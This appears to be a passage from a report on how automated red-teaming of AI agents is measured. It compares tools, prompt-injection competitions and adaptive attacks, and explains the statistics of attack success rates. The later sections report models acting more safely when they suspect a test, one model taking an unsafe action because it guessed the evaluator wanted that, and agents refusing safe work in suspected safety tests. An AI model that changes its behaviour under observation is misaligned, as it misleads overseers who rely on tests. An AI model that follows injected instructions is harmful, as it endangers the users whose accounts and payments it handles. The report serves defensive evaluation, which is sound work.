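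The Alliance also rates PyRIT at 95% or more for core red-teaming tasks, 80% for prompt-based tests of agents, 40% for checking what an agent really does, 90% for fitting into automated software pipelines and 30% for reporting. These ratings are not measurements, and the Alliance doesn't say what it counted to reach them, so nobody could reproduce them. The 40% is especially puzzling because the Alliance explains in the accompanying text that PyRIT cannot natively observe an agent's behaviour beyond the model's responses.

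PyRIT needs a lot of human help. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it has no official curated library of attacks, and users may have to write their own connections to agents. They must also find a model that will write attacks and a scoring model that judges them well. Microsoft's own team advises having a skilled security professional direct the tool and investigate what it finds. For a small company without one, the software alone would solve only part of the problem.

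GreyZone suggests that engineering can close some of these gaps. Zhou and colleagues connected PyRIT to real applications and did the outcome checks themselves, and PyRIT performed as well as any of its competitors. In the scored runs, only PyRIT got the confidential memo out of Clawith's private agent, even though the Alliance lists multi-agent testing as unsupported by the tool. PyRIT had to send messages to only one of the two agents, and the researchers' checks could detect what passed between them. PyRIT's coverage can therefore be narrow or fairly broad, depending on what its users build around it.

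### Many attacks, few kinds

A vendor may report testing an agent with thousands of attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether a larger number makes the agent safer. Developers often collect the attacks that worked and retrain the model to resist them, so the study compared the defences that two such collections produced.

One study ran two published attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the same 560 practice tasks. Against an agent built on the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once in 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded in 33% and produced 4,282. The study then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's working attacks and tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three kinds of attack not used in the training.

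They repeated this with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and used two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to copy correct actions. Reinforcement learning rewards it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 40, that the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. Lower numbers are better.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
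|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 |

PISmith found more attacks but gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. Only the first difference is large, and the others come down to one or two tasks. On Llama, the two collections were nearly the same size (1,783 attacks and 1,671), so those results are little help in judging the effect of quantity. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, adds that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them. The study is good evidence that a bigger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but only weak evidence that a bigger collection is usually worse.

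He et al. suspect that PISmith's extra attacks were mostly repeats. Rewarding a generator for each success favours finding one method that works and reusing it on the next task. Both tools include features meant to encourage variety, but these compare the wording of attacks, and two messages with almost no words in common can mislead the agent in the same way.

To test this, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. They reduced these descriptions to a set of basic strategies and scored, from 0 to 1, how well that set explained a family of attacks the generator had never produced. If a generator kept discovering new strategies, its score should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, while PISmith's stayed flat or drifted down after the first rounds.

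The researchers' own generator, which earns an additional reward for unfamiliar strategies, reached about 0.60 and 0.77. It had an advantage in this comparison because it trains on a version of the same score. Language models also did both the describing and the grading. But the general pattern has some support elsewhere. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), a three-run experiment by a Microsoft employee, an attacking model grew more successful during training while its attacks became less varied. The target was a chat model with no tools.

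Most companies have to read test reports but will not retrain a model. Suppose a report on the procurement agent lists 500 successful attacks, and 490 of them reword the same false claim in an invoice. The company has one serious weakness and perhaps a few others, and the total doesn't show which attacks the tool never tried. A breakdown by type of attack and point of entry would be far more useful than the total.

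*AutoPI* (2026) similarly argues for reporting the variety of techniques as a result in its own right. It also finds that existing lists of techniques have overlapping categories, so two vendors could classify the same attacks differently. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) divided attacks on language models into 24 combinations of target and technique, and found no standard test for at least 18 of them in six public benchmarks.

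Newer tools may do better. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking agent trained by self-play. The agent is explicitly meant to vary its attacks, work against unfamiliar systems, and stay within the limits of what a real attacker could control.

### The case for automation

Automated tools can run overnight, repeat a test after every change and scan software that the security team has no time to examine. Two of the most detailed accounts of these benefits come from organisations describing tools they built.

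Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, present AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source framework from Tencent's Zhuque Lab. They argue that no single method suits a whole pipeline, and they use a different one for each of four layers:

- **Infrastructure:** fixed rules identify more than 75 AI software components and check them against over 1,400 known vulnerabilities.
- **Tools and connectors:** a language model inspects MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to an agent.
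- **Agent behaviour:** an attacking agent holds conversations with the target.
- **Model:** a large library of known attacks measures how often the model produces harmful content.

Scanning connectors fills a gap in chat-based tests. If a server's source code is available, AI-Infra-Guard reads it and looks for ways an outsider's input could reach a dangerous function. If it isn't, the software lists the server's tools, reads their descriptions and calls the tools to see what they return. Repeating the scan whenever a supplier updates a connector would give a company some protection against one that turns malicious after approval.

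Yang and colleagues call false alarms the dominant failure of language models that audit software, and they devote a substantial part of each detection rule to what the model should not report. They measured the problem in a related scanner that checks "skills", the add-on packages that users install in an agent. Tested with nine models, the scanner caught 95% to 99.7% of unsafe packages but also flagged 1% to 19% of safe ones.

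With Claude Opus 4.6, the scanner caught 99.7% of unsafe packages and wrongly flagged 6.6% of safe ones. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of its warnings in a company than in the test, because the published figures imply that about 70% of the test packages were unsafe, which is probably far more than a company would meet. If a company scanned 1,000 packages of which ten were unsafe, it could expect to catch all ten and to investigate about 65 false alarms. That is still much less work than reading all 1,000 by hand. Tencent built both the scanner and the test, so another organisation's results would be more convincing.

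When AI-Infra-Guard tests agent behaviour, it tries to base its findings on evidence rather than opinion. In some tests, it plants a harmless marker and reports a weakness only if the marker comes back. It also saves money by starting with mild attacks, dropping attack routes that the agent doesn't have, and stopping once it has confirmed a type of weakness.

However, it can attack this layer only through conversation. To simulate a malicious document, it puts the document's text into a chat message. The procurement agent might treat an invoice pasted into a chat differently from one it retrieves from the mailbox, and the test would bypass the email filter and the connector. Yang and colleagues also rate their evidence for authorisation failures as subjective, because the software has to judge from a reply whether the user was entitled to what the agent disclosed.

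In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) claim that their agent reduces weeks of work to hours. A tester states a goal in plain language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, writes the code, runs the attacks and sorts the results. All three authors work for Dreadnode, and the agent requires access to the company's platform.

In their example, the agent carried out 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, running 7,727 trials without anyone writing code. That would be very hard to do by hand. But Llama Scout was running as a chat model, with no connectors, stored data or accounts to attack, and the attacks aimed to elicit harmful or biased text. They did not time experts doing the same job, so the "weeks" they give for it are an estimate from experience. They expect a full assessment to take days.

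The reported success rate of 85% also looks too high. It is 573 findings divided by 674 attacks, but the same results list 253 of those attacks as refusals. That leaves 421 attacks, or 62%, in which the model complied fully or partly. The difference between 573 and 421 is 152, exactly the number of low-severity findings, so the reported rate seems to count some refusals as successes. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated scorers make mistakes, and their platform recalculates the totals when a person corrects a finding.

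Dreadnode's independently checked result of 25% in GreyZone is not directly comparable, because the targets and objectives were different. It still suggests that a buyer should ask for results on agents with tools and ask who decided whether each attack had worked.

Repeatability may be the most useful benefit for a company that already has a security team. Dreadnode's agent produces scripts that people can inspect and run again, and PyRIT keeps records that let a tester replay a conversation. After the procurement agent's vendor replaces its model, the company could rerun every earlier attack the same evening. The agent might still respond differently to identical inputs. In GreyZone, the researchers restored each application to the same starting point every time, but all four services exposed Letta Code's credentials in some runs and not in others.

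## What does a successful or failed attack prove?

A successful attack proves that a route to the harm exists, but not how often the route works or how much effort or money an attacker would need to use it. A failed attack proves much less, because the same attack might work on the next try, or a better attacker might have succeeded. One fraudulent test payment shows that the procurement agent has a weakness, but testers need many failed attempts by capable attackers before they have useful evidence that it is secure.

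### Why testers have to repeat attacks

A language model's output is partly random, so an agent that reads the same invoice twice may pay it one time and query it the next. CAISI measured the effect in an experiment published in January 2025. It gave an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a stranger a harmless email to copying and deleting a user's files. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each attack to 80% with 25 attempts.

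If each of n attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A criminal who could send 100 invoices would probably succeed at least once with an attack that fails 99 times in 100.

The formula can mislead when p is an average. With p = 57%, it predicts almost certain success within 25 attempts, but CAISI's average reached only 80%, probably because some of the tasks had a very low chance of success.

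Suppose testers try an attack once in each of 100 scenarios and succeed in one. The attack might have a 1% chance of success in every scenario, in which case 100 attempts at each would produce at least one success in about 63 of them. Or it might always work in one scenario and never in the other 99, in which case further attempts would not succeed in any new scenarios. The testers can distinguish these cases only by repeating the attack within each scenario. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes a method that needs only a few attempts per target. It estimates how much the chance of success varies between targets, then predicts the success rate for a larger number of attempts.

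Two success rates are comparable only if the attackers had the same number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported 89% for one method of attacking a chat model and 31% for a rival. The winning method could choose the best of 392 responses to each prompt, while the rival had one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. A company comparing two vendors' reports on its agent therefore needs to know how many tries each vendor allowed per attack.

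### What a run of failures rules out

If every attempt fails, the measured success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. The "rule of three" puts its upper limit at about 3/n after n failed attempts, at 95% confidence. The exact limit is the rate p at which (1 − p)^n equals 5%, because at any higher rate, n attempts would all fail less than 5% of the time.

After 300 failed attempts to get a payment out of the procurement agent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 1% per attempt. But an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. To bring the limit for 100 attempts below 5%, the testers would need about 5,800 failures in a row.

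Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial suffers a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, as well as how many patients they followed. For an agent, the equivalent is checking whether each attempted payment went through. Without that check, some of the 300 attacks counted as failures might have succeeded.

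Even with good checks, 3/n is usually too low because the attempts are not independent. Testers tend to reuse a few approaches, and if one rewording of a false claim fails, the next is likely to fail for the same reason. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of ten approaches with 30 rewordings each. The sample for judging whether an eleventh approach would work is then closer to ten than to 300, and ten failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as about 26%. That figure also assumes the testers chose their approaches at random from those available to a criminal.

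*AutoPI* cites a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts. When the attacker had to focus on one technique, the model resisted in 36%. The general attacker had evidently left much of that technique untried.

Real attackers also learn from their failures, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. A test report should therefore state the number of attempts, the variety of approaches and whether the attacker could adapt. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting AI test results may rest on unstated assumptions and misstate the uncertainty.

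### Two public competitions

The 2026 competition that CAISI helped to analyse shows how much the choice of measure matters. Gray Swan, which sells AI red teaming, ran it over three weeks with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on agents built on 13 models, and that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if it caused a harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final reply.

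Participants hijacked every model at least once, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates per scenario were much higher. Participants hijacked Gemini in all 37 scored scenarios and Opus in 13 (35%). The rate per attempt is more relevant to a company worried about a single malicious email, while the rate per scenario is a better guide to what a persistent group could achieve.

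Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus, or roughly 325 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 30 of the 37 scenarios should have produced at least one success. Only 13 did, so either the other 24 were much harder or participants spent less effort on them.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, proposed the competition, and its models performed best. However, participants saw the models under random names, which would have made it hard to favour one.

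Attacks that worked on strong models usually worked on weaker ones, but rarely the other way round. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Those that had worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus and succeeded 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Opus figures are approximate because they come from only 44 attacks. A company that moves its procurement agent to a cheaper model should not assume that a good result carries over, and it should not trust a strong model just because attacks collected from weak ones fail on it.

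Many successful attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. This makes it harder to tell whether a fix has worked. If an attack worked half the time before the fix, a single failure afterwards is weak evidence of improvement. Five failures in a row would be stronger evidence, since they would happen only about 3% of the time if nothing had changed.

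The competition's rates are not estimates of how often criminals would succeed. Participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action they had to cause, which a real attacker would first have to discover. The organisers also turned off filters outside the models. But participants could not build up an attack over several exchanges. The tests used models from 2025, and later models may perform differently.

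*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on an earlier, larger Gray Swan contest, held in March and April 2025, in which 1.8 million attempts on 22 models led to more than 60,000 successes. The researchers then selected strong attacks from the contest and reran them on 19 models. With one attempt per behaviour, these attacks produced 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and most models came close to 100% within 10 to 100 attempts. These rates apply to an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks.

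About 3% of all attempts succeeded in both contests. This doesn't mean that security stayed the same, because the 2026 contest had different models and scenarios and usually required attackers to hide what they had done.

### Fixed and adapted attacks

A fixed test repeats a prepared set of attacks, which makes it easy to compare models or check for old weaknesses. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the target and changes the attack. The two gave very different results in CAISI's January 2025 experiment. The strongest existing attack hijacked the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent in 11% of cases. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for that model using some of the office tasks in AgentDojo. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks they had not used, and the new attacks also worked in the other three simulated settings.

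Newer models show the same pattern. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the AI search company Perplexity, tested agents built on seven models against malicious instructions collected from real websites. The attacks succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks when used unchanged. When software could revise them after each failure, with up to 64 attempts, they succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against the other five.

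Some of that increase may come from more attempts. Kimi K2's starting rate was 0.59%, so 64 independent repetitions of the original attacks would have raised it to at most about 32%. The revised attacks reached 95%, so adaptation must explain most of the increase. For Sonnet 5, which started at 2%, repetition alone could explain the rise to 31%.

The newest comparable result shows how much whether a target passes a test depends on the attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Google DeepMind, November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues had 16 cooperating agents search for an attack in each of 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each target resisted every attempt.

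| Target model | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

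A tester who used only the weaker attacker would have recorded no successes against Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios. By the rule of three, that result would put the upper limit on the attack success rate at about 3%. With the same number of attempts, the stronger attacker succeeded in 13% of scenarios. The limit accounts only for chance variation in the results of one kind of attacker, so a better attacker can exceed it.

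Older fixed tests would also have given too favourable a picture. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Those attacks can no longer show how well the best models would resist a determined attacker.

In each scenario, the attacker tried to make the agent take an unrelated but mostly harmless action, such as recording a health reading while booking a tutor. A model might follow an instruction like that and still refuse to pay a stranger, so the table doesn't predict how often these models would make a fraudulent payment. Kurakin and colleagues respond that an attacker could combine harmless steps into a harmful sequence. They turned off the Gemini models' external defences and tested no Claude or GPT models, so the results don't show that Gemini 4 Argon is the safest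 choice.

An attacker may also be better at attacking some companies' models than others. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) advises caution when comparing models on its injection test because Gray Swan had trained the attacking software against Claude models.

### Likelihood, cost and severity

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish red-teaming that measures a success rate from red-teaming that provides an "existence proof", an example showing that a failure can happen. If testers get one unapproved payment through the procurement agent, whether in two attempts or 2,000, its owner can no longer argue that the system makes such payments impossible.

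To estimate the likelihood of a successful attack, testers need to know how reliable the attack is. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) recommends running each attack many times, because real attackers have limited time and resources. Testers should also record the number of attempts before the first success, what they needed to know about the company, and whether anyone noticed the attack.

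Detection can matter as much as the success rate. *AutoPI* points out that each failed attempt gives the defenders a chance to catch the attacker. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with unlimited attempts and no risk of detection would eventually succeed. If the company notices 5% of the failures and blocks the attacker, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about 17%. A red-team exercise that includes the defenders can estimate both the success rate and the detection rate, whereas a test of the model alone estimates only the success rate.

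The severity depends mainly on the agent's permissions. Restricting them can reduce the harm without changing the model's success rate at all.

CAISI recommends reporting results for each task because an average gives a harmless email the same weight as the theft of a user's files. In its experiment, getting the agent to run a malicious program was easy and dangerous. Large-scale data theft had a low success rate, but CAISI still considered it serious because of the possible damage.

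The type of harm can also affect how often an attack works. In Chen and colleagues' tests, adapted attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 41% of tasks where the attacker wanted only to change the agent's answer, but in 8% of those where the goal was to change data or settings. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81% and 29%. A single average would underestimate the risk of misleading answers and overestimate the risk of altered records.

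### When a failed attack is not a defence

An agent can avoid causing harm without recognising that anyone attacked it. *AgentCanary* (2026) scored agents separately on avoiding harmful outcomes and on showing awareness of the attack. In eight of twelve combinations of model and indirect-injection test, the agents scored well on outcomes but poorly on awareness. For example, the procurement agent might miss a malicious instruction in an invoice because it misread the file, then obey that instruction once someone fixes the fault.

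A model can recognise an attack and still follow it. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify web pages as safe or malicious, and separately to carry out tasks using the same pages. In 74% of cases where a model followed a malicious instruction, it had correctly flagged the page in the classification test. A vendor that reports only how well its model detects attacks has therefore not shown that an agent built on the model would refuse to act on them.

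Scoring errors can also make one agent look safer than another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and an automated judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. For the procurement agent, checking the payment records would avoid most of this problem.

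### Agents that recognise a test

If an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, its test results may not represent its behaviour in real use. *SayDo* (2026) looked for such suspicions in the visible reasoning of models controlling simulated robots. They appeared in 6% of the longer runs involving hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of the cases, acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test.

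This suggests that tests can underestimate risk, but the models' suspicion that they were being tested may not have caused the safer behaviour. They may have suspected a test mainly when the danger was obvious, and obvious dangers are also easier to avoid. In one run, a model reasoned that refusing might be correct, but guessed that the evaluator wanted it to continue and carried out the unsafe action. The results also come from robot tasks, so the size of the effect may differ for office agents.

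*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, warns that the bias can make an agent look either less safe or safer than it is. An agent that thinks it is taking a performance test may rush to finish and take more risks, while one that suspects a safety test may refuse even safe work. A procurement agent that thinks the money is imaginary might make a payment it would otherwise question. Even a successful attack can therefore be misleading if the test is obviously artificial.

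Checking once whether a model recognises tests doesn't rule out that the agent recognised the one it was given. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and concluded that different methods of measuring this awareness measure different things. It is more useful to make the copy of the pipeline realistic, with plausible suppliers, amounts and correspondence, and to read any reasoning the agent makes available. If the agent mentions a test, testers should report that attempt separately and repeat the attack in a more convincing setting.
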